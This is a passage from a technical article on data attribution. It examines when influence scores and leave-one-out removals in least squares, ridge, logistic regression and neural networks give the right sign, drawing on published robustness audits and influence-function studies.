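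On the gene data, the adaptive algorithm needed 172 removals, while removing the 656 points with the highest first-order scores wasn't enough. Ranking points by their exact individual effects also failed on the gene and house-price data.

Huang and colleagues were looking for failures, so these results don't show how often the simpler rankings fail. They also report two real datasets on which every method found a set whose removal reversed the sign. The adaptive algorithm with exact effects passed all their tests, and they found it to fail only on deliberately constructed data. It is slower, but still practical for a regression. With 75,000 points and 50 predictors, it took 76 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for the first-order method.

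### Finding small sets that reverse a coefficient

Interest in such sets grew after Broderick, Giordano and Meager audited several well-known economics studies in 2020. One was a randomized trial of microcredit (small loans to people with little access to banks) in Mexico, with over 16,500 households. Dropping 15 households gave a statistically significant result of the opposite sign.

Reversing only the sign of the estimate requires removing even fewer observations. In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Freund and Hopkins (2023) calculated the smallest number for seven microcredit trials. Removing one observation was enough in Mexico, out of 16,560, and in Ethiopia, out of 3,113. The other five trials required removing between 6 observations, out of 6,863 in India, and 15, out of 961 in Mongolia.

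These figures are exact because each trial has only one predictor, which records whether a person was offered credit, so the slope is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes. The best way to lower it with k removals is to drop the highest outcomes in the treated group, the lowest in the untreated group, or some of each. An algorithm needs to try only the possible ways of dividing k between the two groups. The first-order method found a set of the smallest possible size in five of the seven trials, and the adaptive algorithm did so in all seven.

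Konrad and Kuschnig have an exact method for a continuous predictor. For a line through the origin, removing a set S changes the slope by the sum of $x_ie_i$ over S divided by the sum of $x_i^2$ over the remaining points. To find the set of size k with the largest ratio, the algorithm starts with a guess $\eta$ for the maximum and gives each point the score $x_ie_i + \eta x_i^2$. It selects the k points with the highest scores, uses their actual ratio as the next guess, and repeats until the set stops changing. The second term accounts for amplification by raising the scores of high-leverage points. Trying every set of 10 points out of 100 would take about 200 days at a million sets per second, but each round of this algorithm takes time proportional to the number of points.

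The method handles an intercept or control variables by estimating their contribution from the full data and subtracting it once, without re-estimating it when points are removed. In the five-point dataset, removing the point at x = 9 this way changes the slope from 0.4 to 0.57, while a full refit changes it to 1. The algorithm therefore finds the best set for a slightly different problem than the full refit, and the results can differ greatly when a removed point has high leverage.

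### Ruling such sets out

Finding a set of points whose removal reverses the sign gives only an upper limit on how many removals it takes, because a smaller set may exist. Freund and Hopkins found published studies that overlooked this. One, on incarceration in the American South, reported that reversing its result would require removing at least 19% of its 504 observations. Freund and Hopkins reversed it by removing 28, less than 6%.

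Sometimes it is easy to rule out a reversal. In the five-point dataset the labels rise with x, so every line fitted to two or more of the points slopes upward, and no removal can make the slope negative. In general the problem is hard. Moitra and Rohatgi showed that, under standard assumptions about computation, the worst-case running time of any exact algorithm grows like the number of points raised to a power that increases with the number of coefficients. (Their proof is for a version that allows partial removal.)

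Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, avoid this obstacle by settling for a lower bound instead of the exact number. They split the effect of a removal into its first-order part and the remainder, then bound how large each can be for any set of a given size. The bounds hold for every dataset but are close to the true values only if the data are reasonably well behaved.

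The tests cover 14 regressions from three economics papers. One paper examines whether dictatorships overstate their economic growth, using 3,895 observations and 209 coefficients. The adaptive algorithm can reverse its main coefficient by removing 110 observations, and the new bound shows that removing 0.7% of the data, or about 27 observations, is never enough. For one regression in a study of cash transfers, the lower and upper limits are both 5 of 4,543 observations, so the answer is exact.

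The same bounds apply to a prediction if we replace the coefficient with $x_t'b$. Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest using them in data attribution to find how few removals could move a prediction across a decision threshold. They also constructed a dataset in which a few removals greatly change a coefficient, but the first-order and adaptive methods find only much larger sets.

Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025) prove in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* that removing any small fraction of a large sample barely changes the coefficients if the observations are independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails and no predictor is close to a combination of the others. The result holds even if the true relationship isn't linear, and even if someone chooses the removals to change the coefficients as much as possible. A handful of removals therefore shouldn't reverse a result in such data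 unless the coefficient was already close to zero.

Azar and colleagues then looked at why two of the audited studies were so sensitive to removing observations. In the cash-transfer data, many of the influential observations had outcomes 5 or 10 standard deviations above the mean, and some were more than 20 above. In the growth data, the influential observations came from a few countries and years, so they weren't independent. They refitted both studies with the Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight than squared loss does. Reversing the cash-transfer results then took roughly two to six times as many removals, and reversing the growth result took over 50% more.

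## Ridge regression and fits that pass through every point

The formulas so far are for ordinary least squares with a unique solution. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large coefficients and chooses $b$ to minimize

$$\sum_j (y_j - x_j'b)^2 + \lambda\,b'b$$

The ridge solution is $(X'X+\lambda I)^{-1}X'y$. Deleting point i does not change $\lambda I$, so the earlier derivation works with $A = X'X+\lambda I$. The prediction change is still $-c_ie_i/(1-h_i)$, with the leverage $h_i$ and cross-leverage $c_i$ calculated from the new $A$. Tipton (2026) proves the ridge version this way in *Designing for Prediction*. In *Ridge Regularization*, Hastie (2020) prefers to change the point's label instead of deleting the point, and credits this argument to Golub and colleagues.

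The penalty doesn't have to treat all coefficients alike. Analysts usually leave the intercept unpenalized, which replaces the first diagonal entry of $\lambda I$ with zero. For the point at x = 9, with only the slope penalized, the test input at x = 6 and the test label at 4, this gives:

| $\lambda$ | Leverage | Residual | Prediction with the point | Prediction without it | First-order estimate for the loss | Actual change in loss |
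|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | -0.40 | 3.20 | 6.00 | -0.358 | +3.360 |
| 1 | 0.91 | -0.35 | 3.18 | 5.25 | -0.321 | +0.884 |
| 2 | 0.89 | -0.31 | 3.15 | 4.71 | -0.284 | -0.206 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 2.60 | 1.91 | +0.851 | +2.412 |

A penalty of 2 hardly changes the full fit, but it removes the sign reversal. It mainly changes the refitted line, because the four remaining inputs are close together and constrain the slope only weakly. At a penalty of 50, the line is so flat that the point at x = 9 lies above it, and the point is helpful.

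The algebra of the sign is unchanged, so a harmful score is still the only kind that can be wrong. The result that every point helps on average doesn't carry over, because it relied on the coefficients being unbiased and uncorrelated with the residuals, and neither is true of a penalized fit.

### A penalty set per training example

Many models are fit by minimizing the average loss plus a fixed penalty. This is equivalent to minimizing the summed loss plus a penalty proportional to the number of training points, so removing a point also weakens the penalty. Cui defines removal this way, dividing the summed loss by n - 1 instead of n and keeping the penalty coefficient fixed.

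The formula above no longer gives the whole effect. Suppose the penalty is 2 per example, so the total is 10 for five points and 8 for four. The line fitted to all five points passes through the point at x = 9, so removing that point would change nothing if the total penalty stayed fixed. Because the total drops to 8, the slope rises, the prediction at x = 6 goes from 3 to 3.23, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.59. The point has no residual, so it increases the loss only by raising the total penalty.

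An influence score can include the point's share of the ridge penalty, but this makes its sign less reliable, even when the score estimates the change in the prediction. With a penalty of 2.6 per example, the first-order estimate is that removing the point at x = 9 lowers the prediction by 0.007, but removing it actually raises the prediction by 0.009.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, keep the total penalty fixed for simplicity. They note that letting it shrink may seem more natural but would not change their large-sample results, which concern average error. For a single point's score, the choice can matter even in a large dataset, because shrinking the penalty and removing the point both have effects of about 1/n.

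Stopping gradient descent early causes a similar problem. The stopped fit also minimizes squared error plus a penalty, but according to *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* (2024), the penalty depends on the data. Deleting a point changes the penalty, so the ridge shortcut doesn't apply.

### A leverage of 1

Without a penalty, leverage can reach 1. This happens in the five-point dataset if we add a predictor that equals 1 for the point at x = 9 and 0 for the others, as if that point were the only member of a category. Least squares then fits y = x to the other four points and gives the new predictor a coefficient of -5, so the fit passes through (9, 4). It would pass through the point at x = 9 whatever its label was.

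The point's residual and $1-h_i$ are both zero, so the removal formula gives 0/0. The first-order score is zero because it is proportional to the residual. Reducing the point's weight has no effect either, since any positive weight makes the fit match the label. When the weight reaches zero, nothing determines the category's coefficient. Tipton notes that this makes leave-one-out prediction undefined when a category has only one member.

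To define the effect of removal, we need a rule for choosing among the equally good fits. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients and is the limit of ridge regression as the penalty goes to zero. Under this rule, the category's coefficient becomes 0. For a test input at x = 6 in the same category, removal changes the prediction from 1 to 6, although the first-order score is zero. Outside the category, the prediction at x = 6 is 6 with or without the point.

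### When every point has leverage 1

If there are at least as many coefficients as training points and the rows of $X$ are linearly independent, some choice of coefficients fits every label exactly. Every leverage is then 1 and every residual is 0. The removal formula no longer applies, but we can derive a replacement by starting with a small ridge penalty and letting it go to zero.

Let $K = XX'$, the matrix of inner products between training inputs. For ridge regression without a separate unpenalized intercept, the residuals and leverages satisfy

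$$e_i = \lambda\,[(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y]_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-h_i = \lambda\,[(K+\lambda I)^{-1}]_{ii}$$

Both go to zero with $\lambda$, but $\lambda$ cancels from their ratio. In the limit, the left-out residual (point i's residual from the fit without it) is

$$\frac{[K^{-1}y]_i}{[K^{-1}]_{ii}}$$

The cross-leverage has a limit too. It equals $[(K+\lambda I)^{-1}Xx_t]_i$, which becomes $[K^{-1}Xx_t]_i$, still the weight of label i in the test prediction. So the prediction changes by

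$$p_i = -\frac{[K^{-1}y]_i}{[K^{-1}]_{ii}}\,[K^{-1}Xx_t]_i$$

Like the ordinary formula, this one is minus the label's weight times the left-out residual. But here we can't calculate the left-out residual from the residual in the full fit.

Hastie and colleagues derive the expression for the left-out residual by taking this limit, as a shortcut for cross-validation. When the intercept is unpenalized, they subtract the row and column means from $K$ and use a pseudoinverse. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting Beyond Prediction*, derive the same expression geometrically. They show that the coefficients after removal are the orthogonal projection of the full coefficients onto the space spanned by the remaining inputs, so removal never lengthens the coefficient vector.

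Two training points are enough to see the formula at work. Let the inputs be (1, 0) and (1, 1), with labels 0 and 1, and let the test input be (1, 2) with label 1.2. The coefficients are (0, 1), so the prediction is 2 and the test loss is 0.64. The matrices are

$$K = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad K^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

which give $K^{-1}y = (-1, 1)$ and, since $Xx_t = (1, 3)$, label weights of (-1, 2).

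| Removed point | Left-out residual | Label's weight | New prediction | Loss | The point is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | -1/2 = -0.5 | -1 | 2 - 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.64 → 0.09 | harmful |
| (1, 1) | 1/1 = 1 | 2 | 2 - 2 = 0 | 0.64 → 1.44 | helpful |

Refitting confirms both rows. Without the first point, the shortest coefficient vector that fits the second is (0.5, 0.5), which predicts 1.5. Without the second point, the shortest vector that fits the first point's label of 0 is (0, 0), which predicts 0. Both first-order scores are zero, even though one point is harmful and the other is helpful.

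### Why the scores are zero

The zero scores are the correct derivatives, because the fit already matches every label and so doesn't change when the points' weights change slightly. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, prove a general version for methods meant to remove the influence of some training data from a trained model. If the model fits every training example exactly and an exact fit minimizes each example's loss, all the loss gradients are zero. Any update built from those gradients, including an influence-function update, leaves the model unchanged, apart from any random noise the method adds.

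When the model fits every point exactly, the effect of removing a point also depends on how we retrain. If we delete the first of the two points and continue gradient descent from (0, 1), the coefficients don't change, because they still fit the second point, and the prediction stays at 2. If we restart gradient descent from zero, it finds the minimum-norm solution, which predicts 1.5. Block and colleagues argue that a model that minimizes the loss on the remaining data may still carry information about the deleted data, so they define the result of removal as the simplest exact fit to the remaining data. For a linear model, if we measure simplicity by the length of the coefficient vector, this is the minimum-norm fit. Their method recovers it exactly, using the gradients of the model's predictions instead of the gradients of the loss.

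Adding a small ridge penalty makes the scores nonzero but still unreliable. With $\lambda = 0.01$ in the two-point case, the estimated changes in test loss are -0.014 for removing the first point and -0.030 for removing the second, so both points look harmful, the second more so. Removing the first point actually changes the loss by -0.51, but removing the second changes it by +0.85. The penalty leaves tiny residuals, and their signs still give the direction in which the prediction starts to move as a point is downweighted. But the leverages are about 0.98 and 0.99, and removing the second point entirely moves the prediction far past the label.

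The penalty also turns the jump into a steep but continuous change. If we reduce the first point's weight while keeping a very small penalty $\lambda$, the prediction stays near 2 until the weight is almost as small as $\lambda$. The prediction is halfway from 2 to 1.5 when the weight is about $2\lambda$.

### When one more sample raises the expected error

When there are more samples than coefficients and the linear model is correct, every point helps on average. With fewer samples than coefficients, a point may not help on average, even when the model is correct and the labels are no noisier than usual.

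Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, showed this with d = 1,000 coefficients. The inputs were independent standard normal variables, the true coefficient vector had length 1, and the label noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. Nakkiran fitted minimum-norm least squares to training sets of different sizes and averaged the test error over 50 trials. The error fell at first, rose to a peak at 1,000 samples, and then fell again.

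For n below d, the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise in the test label is approximately

$$\left(1-\frac{n}{d}\right)\|\beta\|^2 + \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n}$$

where $\beta$ is the true coefficient vector and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. The first term is the error from directions that the training inputs don't yet cover, and each new sample reduces it by 1/d, or 0.001 here. The second term is the error from fitting the noise. Setting the derivative to zero puts the minimum at n = 900, so in this approximation the expected error rises from 900 samples to 1,000:

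| Samples | Expected excess error | Reduction in first term from one more sample | Increase in second term from one more sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.001 | 0.00004 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 950 | 0.24 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 990 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Past the peak, the error doesn't return to 0.19 until there are about 1,053 samples.

Nakkiran also gives the exact increase in the noise term for one new input $x$. Let $a$ hold the weights of the combination of existing inputs that comes closest to $x$, and let $x_\perp$ be the part of $x$ that this combination can't reproduce. The increase is

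$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+\|a\|^2}{\|x_\perp\|^2}$$

The new fit has to close the gap between the old fit's prediction and the new label while still fitting the old labels exactly, so its coefficients can change only along $x_\perp$. The numerator is the noise in that gap, with 1 from the new label and $\|a\|^2$ from the old ones. If $x_\perp$ is short, closing the gap takes a large change in the coefficients. The squared length of $x_\perp$ averages $d - n$, which is 500 at 500 samples but only 10 at 990. The removal formula contains the same quantity, because $1/[K^{-1}]_{ii}$ is the squared length of the part of input $i$ orthogonal to the other inputs.

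The approximate error formula is a limit in which n and d grow together in a fixed ratio. It doesn't quite prove that more data hurts, because that claim holds the number of coefficients fixed as the sample grows, and the error at any finite size could differ from the limit. In *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator*, Li, Xie and Wang (2020) proved central limit theorems that show how far the prediction error typically differs from the limit, without requiring normal inputs. With 100 coefficients, they found pairs of sample sizes below 100 for which the 95% interval for the error at the larger size lies entirely above the interval at the smaller size. The intervals are large-sample approximations, but in simulations with 150 to 450 coefficients and two-thirds as many samples, they contained the actual error about 94% of the time.

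A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the rise in Nakkiran's setting. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) prove that with independent standard normal inputs and the best penalty, the expected test error never increases with another sample, for any n and d. The best total penalty is $d\sigma^2/\|\beta\|^2$, which would be 10 in the experiment above. Because it doesn't depend on n, the model stays optimally tuned when a point is removed and the total penalty is fixed, whereas a penalty set per example would become too weak. But they also construct a case, with non-normal inputs and noise that varies from input to input, in which more samples raise the expected error even under the best ridge penalty.

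## What carries over to logistic regression and neural networks

In least squares, the first-order estimate always has the right sign for a prediction, and its sign for the test loss can be wrong only when the score labels the point harmful. The same asymmetry holds for any convex test loss, provided the estimated change in the model's output is in the right direction. Logistic regression has a convex loss, but the estimated direction can be wrong. Neural networks also have no guarantee that the direction is right.

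### Convex losses

Let $z$ be a linear model's output for a test case, $\Delta$ the actual change in that output when a training point is removed, and $\hat\Delta$ the estimated change. If the test loss is $\ell(z)$, its first-order estimated change is $\ell'(z)\hat\Delta$. A convex function never falls below its tangent line, so the actual change satisfies

$$\ell(z+\Delta)-\ell(z) \;\ge\; \ell'(z)\,\Delta$$

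Suppose $\hat\Delta$ and $\Delta$ have the same sign. If the estimated change in loss is positive, then $\ell'(z)\Delta$ is also positive, so the loss must rise and the point is helpful, as estimated. If the estimated change is negative, the inequality only limits how far the loss can fall. The loss could still rise, because the output may overshoot the minimum.

In least squares, the first-order change in the coefficients is the exact change multiplied by $1-h_i$, so the two have the same direction. If a point is scored as helpful, meaning that removing it is estimated to raise the loss, then removing it does raise the loss. This holds for any smooth convex loss, including a total over many test cases. An estimated decrease can still be wrong. With absolute error in place of squared error, removing the point at x = 9 from the five-point dataset is estimated to lower the loss at x = 6 by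 0.224, but it raises the loss from 0.8 to 2.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression models the probability $p$ that a label is 1. Its output, the log-odds $\log(p/(1-p))$, is linear in the coefficients, and the usual log loss is convex in the log-odds.

Log loss also rules out overshooting for a single test case. If the test label is 1, the loss keeps falling no matter how far the log-odds rise, so a score can have the wrong sign only if the estimate gets the direction of the change in log-odds wrong, which can happen.

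Suppose we fit a logistic regression without a penalty to 14 training points. Five are at x = -1, and four of those have the label 1. Eight are at x = 0, and seven of those have the label 1. The last is at x = 1 and has the label 0. The fitted log-odds are 1.10 - 1.10x, which gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.5 at the three inputs. If we remove the point at x = 1, only two inputs remain, so the new fit exactly matches the proportion labeled 1 at each, 0.8 and 0.875. The log-odds become 1.95 + 0.56x.

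To compare this with the first-order estimate, we need the Hessian of the total training loss:

$$H = \sum_j \hat y_j(1-\hat y_j)\,x_jx_j'$$

Here $\hat y_j$ is the fitted probability for point j. The first-order change in the coefficients is $H^{-1}x_i(\hat y_i-y_i)$. For the point at x = 1, this is an increase of 0.30 in the intercept and 0.80 in the slope, while the actual increases are 0.85 and 1.66.

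At x = -0.45, the estimated change in the log-odds is therefore 0.30 - 0.45 × 0.80 = -0.06, but the actual change is +0.10. If the test label there is 1, removing the point is estimated to raise the log loss by 0.010 but actually lowers it by 0.016. The point is harmful even though its score classifies it as helpful, which can't happen in least squares.

The old and new lines for the log-odds cross at x = -0.51, whereas the first-order estimate puts the crossing at x = -0.375. The estimate gets the direction of the change wrong only between these two inputs. In least squares the crossing depends only on the training inputs, but in logistic regression it also depends on the weights $\hat y_j(1-\hat y_j)$, which change as the fit changes.

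The estimated effect always has the right sign at the removed point's own input, provided the refit exists. The exact change in the coefficients is $M^{-1}x_i(\hat y_i-y_i)$, where $M$ is the remaining points' Hessian averaged along the straight path from the old coefficients to the new ones. The estimate uses $H$ in place of $M$. Both $x_i'M^{-1}x_i$ and $x_i'H^{-1}x_i$ are positive, so the actual and estimated log-odds at $x_i$ both move away from the removed label.

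### Why one Newton step is no longer exact

A Newton step replaces the loss on the remaining points with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at the current coefficients, then moves to the minimum of that quadratic. In least squares the loss is quadratic, so one step reaches the refitted coefficients exactly.

In logistic regression, the step drops the removed point's term from the Hessian but leaves the other points' weights unchanged. In the example, it changes the intercept by 0.67 and the slope by 1.78. Both are much closer to the actual changes than the first-order estimates, but they aren't exact because refitting lowers the weight of each point at x = 0 from 0.19 to 0.11 and raises the weight of each point at x = -1 from 0.09 to 0.16.

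For one removed point, the Newton step is the first-order change multiplied by $1/(1-h_i)$, where $h_i$ is now a generalised leverage:

$$h_i = \hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)\,x_i'H^{-1}x_i$$

Rubinstein and Hopkins use this factor in their rescaled influence functions. For the point at x = 1, the leverage is 0.25 × 2.2 = 0.55, so the factor is 1/(1 - 0.55) = 2.22. Multiplying by this factor can't correct an estimate that has the wrong sign. For the prediction at x = -0.45, it moves the estimated change from -0.06 to -0.13, further from the true change of +0.10.

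It can correct an overshoot, but only if we then evaluate the actual loss. Log loss can overshoot when we average it over several test cases. Suppose there are five test cases at x = 0, four with the label 1. Removing the point at x = 1 raises the fitted probability there from 0.75 to 0.875, well past 0.8:

| Estimate | Change in average log loss |
|---|---|
| First-order | -0.015 |
| First-order, multiplied by $1/(1-h_i)$ | -0.033 |
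| Log loss at the first-order coefficients | -0.007 |
| Log loss at the Newton-step coefficients | +0.004 |
| Actual refit | +0.015 |

As in least squares, rescaling the linearised score can't change its sign, and only the Newton step combined with the actual loss gives the correct sign.

### Rescaled influence functions on real data

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested their method on binary classification tasks, using logistic regression with a mild ridge penalty. They used features from frozen pretrained networks for the image, sound and film-review data, and word counts for the emails.

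| Dataset | Classes | Training points (n) | Features (d) | n/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | Natural or artificial sounds | 1,600 | 512 | 3.1 |
| CatDog | Cats or dogs | 9,600 | 2,048 | 4.7 |
| AutoTruck | Automobiles or trucks | 9,600 | 2,048 | 4.7 |
| DogFish | Dogs or fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 0.9 |
| Enron | Spam or legitimate email | 4,137 | 3,294 | 1.3 |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film reviews | 40,000 | 512 | 78 |

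On the first five datasets, they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training points at a time, refitted the model, and compared the actual and estimated effects on test predictions, test loss, and training loss with the removed points included. The rescaled estimates were usually close to the actual effects, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. On ESC-50, some rescaled estimates were noticeably off. On CatDog, the ordinary estimates also ranked the removed sets wrongly.

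To test the effect of the number of training points n, they took smaller and smaller samples of the IMDB data. The two methods agreed when n was much larger than d, but as n fell, the ordinary estimates got worse while the rescaled ones stayed fairly accurate. The gap depends on the leverages, whose average is at most about d/n. In the full IMDB data, d/n is 0.013 and the typical correction is around 1%. In the Enron data, d/n is 0.8, so the correction can be large.

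A stronger ridge penalty also lowers the leverages. On DogFish, ordinary influence functions were accurate only under strong regularisation. This follows from the formula, because a large fixed penalty dominates the Hessian, so removing a point hardly changes the Hessian.

Rubinstein and Hopkins mostly evaluated the loss at the estimated coefficients, so their estimates could correct an overshoot. They also tried the linearised version and saw little difference. Their evidence consists of scatter plots for removed sets, which show that the estimated sizes improve. They did not count wrong signs, so we don't know how often their estimates gave the right sign for a single point's effect.

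The experiment with a mislabelled image removes one point at a time, but it tests only the size of the effect. Removing the planted image always moves the log-odds towards the correct label, so log loss on that label must fall. The prediction cannot overshoot as it can in least squares.

### How fast the errors shrink

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked out how the errors scale in logistic regression with independent standard normal features. They assume that the true coefficient vector has a fixed length, and that both d and the number of removed points, k, are much smaller than $\sqrt n$. For a random set of k points, the average distances between coefficient vectors, up to logarithmic factors, are:

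| Distance | Scaling |
|---|---|
| Newton step to actual refit | $\dfrac{kd}{n^2}$ |
| First-order estimate to Newton step | $\dfrac{k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2}}{n^2}$ |

When one point is removed (k = 1), the Newton step's error is about $d/n^2$ and the first-order estimate's error is about $d^{3/2}/n^2$. Removing one point typically moves the coefficients by about $\sqrt d/n$, so the relative error is about $\sqrt d/n$ for the Newton step and $d/n$ for the first-order estimate. With a million points and 100 features, these are roughly one part in 100,000 and one part in 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

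When a single point is removed, the rates are the same for the worst point in the dataset as for an average one. Normal features produce no isolated inputs like the one at x = 9, so these rates are weak evidence about datasets that contain them. The rates also describe distances between coefficient vectors, so an estimate with a tiny relative error can still have the wrong sign for a test case whose log-odds barely change.

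Earlier analyses assumed that the training loss is strongly curved everywhere. Logistic regression violates this assumption because the curvature shrinks as the coefficients grow and the fitted probabilities approach 0 or 1. A ridge penalty guarantees some curvature, but the penalties used in practice are so small that the resulting error bounds are nearly useless. The 2026 proof requires the loss to be strongly curved only near the end of the Newton step, and the Hessian to change slowly along that step.

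The paper also reports a simulation with 65,536 points and 512 features. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since 512 exceeds $\sqrt{65{,}536} = 256$, but the Newton step was still substantially more accurate than the first-order estimate. Its authors expect similar scaling for many other convex models.

### Where the argument fails for neural networks

The usual losses for neural networks, including squared error and cross-entropy (log loss for any number of classes), are convex in the network's output. The tangent-line inequality therefore still holds if $\Delta$ is the actual change in the output. But the estimated change may have the wrong sign, because the output is not linear in the parameters, the curvature changes as the parameters move, and retraining may end at a different minimum. Both helpful and harmful scores can then be wrong.

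(With several outputs, $\ell'(z)\Delta$ becomes the inner product of the loss gradient and the vector of output changes. The estimated and actual changes must agree on the sign of that product.)

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between influence scores and retraining into five parts:

- Influence functions describe a small move from the trained parameters, while retraining usually starts again from the initial ones.
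- Damping, a constant added to the diagonal of the Hessian so that it can be inverted, acts like a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters.
- Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, so some of the difference after retraining comes from further training.
- The score is a linear approximation.
- Software solves the equations involving the Hessian only approximately.

They trained each network once on all the data and then 20 more times, each time leaving out a different randomly chosen example. Across all tasks, the first three parts accounted for most of the gap. Linearisation, which includes the error from extrapolating a small change in an example's weight to its full removal, contributed much less. In a small transformer language model, stopping before convergence contributed the most.

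They also defined an alternative to retraining, the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the trained network and raises the loss on the chosen example, while penalising changes to the network's other predictions and to its parameters. The table gives the Spearman (rank) correlation between the influence scores and each measured change in test loss, for networks trained on handwritten digits:

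| Network | Retrained from the initial parameters | Retrained from the trained parameters | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | -0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | -0.07 | -0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | -0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

If each correlation is computed from 20 removals, chance alone would produce values of about ±0.23, so the correlations in the first column are indistinguishable from zero. For logistic regression, the correlation with retraining was 0.987.

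Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people usually want. That is a fair defence of using the method to find mislabelled examples, one of the uses they tested, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether retraining without an example would improve the model.

These results are all correlations, so they don't measure how often the scores have the right sign. For example, scores of 1, 2 and 3 have a perfect rank correlation with effects of -2, -1 and 1, but two of the three scores have the wrong sign.

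Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, found another limit of influence scores. A small change in the training loss alters the first update, which changes the gradient at the next one, and so on. The parameters trained with and without the change can drift so far apart that a linear approximation no longer works, even if training involves no randomness. In experiments with BERT, a language model, and ResNet, an image model, the scores predicted the effect of a limited number of training steps but became less accurate as training went on.

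### A larger test on a language model

More recently, Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, removed single examples from the training data of GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, to check an influence method that compresses gradients to save storage. The training set was 1,024 passages from Wikipedia, and they chose 50 of these at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models each missing a different one of the chosen passages, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

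To isolate the effect of each removal, they used the same initial parameters and the same order of examples for all the runs within a seed. They did not replace the removed passage, so its batch had seven examples instead of eight. They then averaged both the scores and the changes in loss over the 50 seeds.

Across 487 test passages, the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects of the 50 removals averaged 0.397 for LoRIF (95% interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGRA, the method it builds on. The interval comes from resampling only the test passages, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing just 50 training passages.

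The correlation is well above zero, unlike the 2022 correlations for retraining from scratch, though the model, the data and the averaging over seeds all differ. It is again only a rank correlation, and Li and colleagues don't report how often the signs agreed. If the scores and effects were normally distributed around zero, a rank correlation of 0.397 would correspond to matching signs about 64% of the time. But if most passages help the model, as seems likely when the training and test text come from the same source, the effects aren't centred on zero and the agreement could be quite different.

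### Random seeds

Even 50 seeds may be too few to establish the sign of a small effect. Suppose the average effect of removing an example is a tenth of the standard deviation between pairs of runs, and the differences are normally distributed. A single pair of runs would then give the wrong sign 46% of the time, and the average of 50 pairs would do so 24% of the time. Reducing the chance of a wrong sign to 5% would take about 270 pairs.

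The scores vary with the seed too. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. One of those images scored high when it came first and much lower when it came second.

One proposal is to define influence as a hypothesis test, by training many models with the example and many without it, then measuring how easily the two sets of results can be told apart. If both sets are normally distributed with the same spread, a single number $\mu$ is enough to measure this. It is the difference between the two means in standard deviations, and its sign gives the direction of the effect.

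This makes the question precise, but an average can hide differences that matter. In one of their examples, removing either of two training points raises accuracy by 0.1 points on average. Removing the first has this effect in every run, while removing the second raises accuracy by 1 point in a tenth of the runs and otherwise does nothing. Someone retraining only once might prefer to remove the first point, while someone training many models and keeping the best might prefer to remove the second.

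Because so much retraining is impractical, the algorithm estimates $\mu$ from one training run on all the data. At each stage it compares the gradients of batches that include the example with those of batches that don't. On the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the scores varied 64% less across three seeds, relative to their average size, than those of an earlier method.

Stable scores can still be wrong. Panda and colleagues checked theirs by using them to look for mislabelled and poisoned examples, but didn't compare the scores' signs with the effects of actually removing single examples.

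### Influence that changes during training

The actual effect of removing an example can also change sign during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a two-layer linear network that learns the features of various animals and plants. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then finer categories.

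Training on "dog" helps the network with "sparrow" while it is learning what animals have in common, but makes it worse on "sparrow" later, when it is learning to tell mammals from birds. Lee and colleagues found this reversal using a formula for the network's influence and a score based on how the losses on two examples vary together when the parameters vary. They confirmed it by retraining without one example and comparing the losses throughout training.

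They also removed examples only during short periods of training. Removing an example did the most damage in the period when its score peaked, which is evidence that the scores capture a causal effect.

Lee and colleagues report that the influence between tokens in language models rises and falls suddenly around known stages of learning. They confirmed a sign change with leave-one-out tests only in the small network, but that result shows that a score computed at the end of training may have the wrong sign for an earlier checkpoint even if the estimate has no error.

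### Telling the causes apart

When a score and a retraining run disagree in sign, several different problems could be responsible, and they call for different checks.

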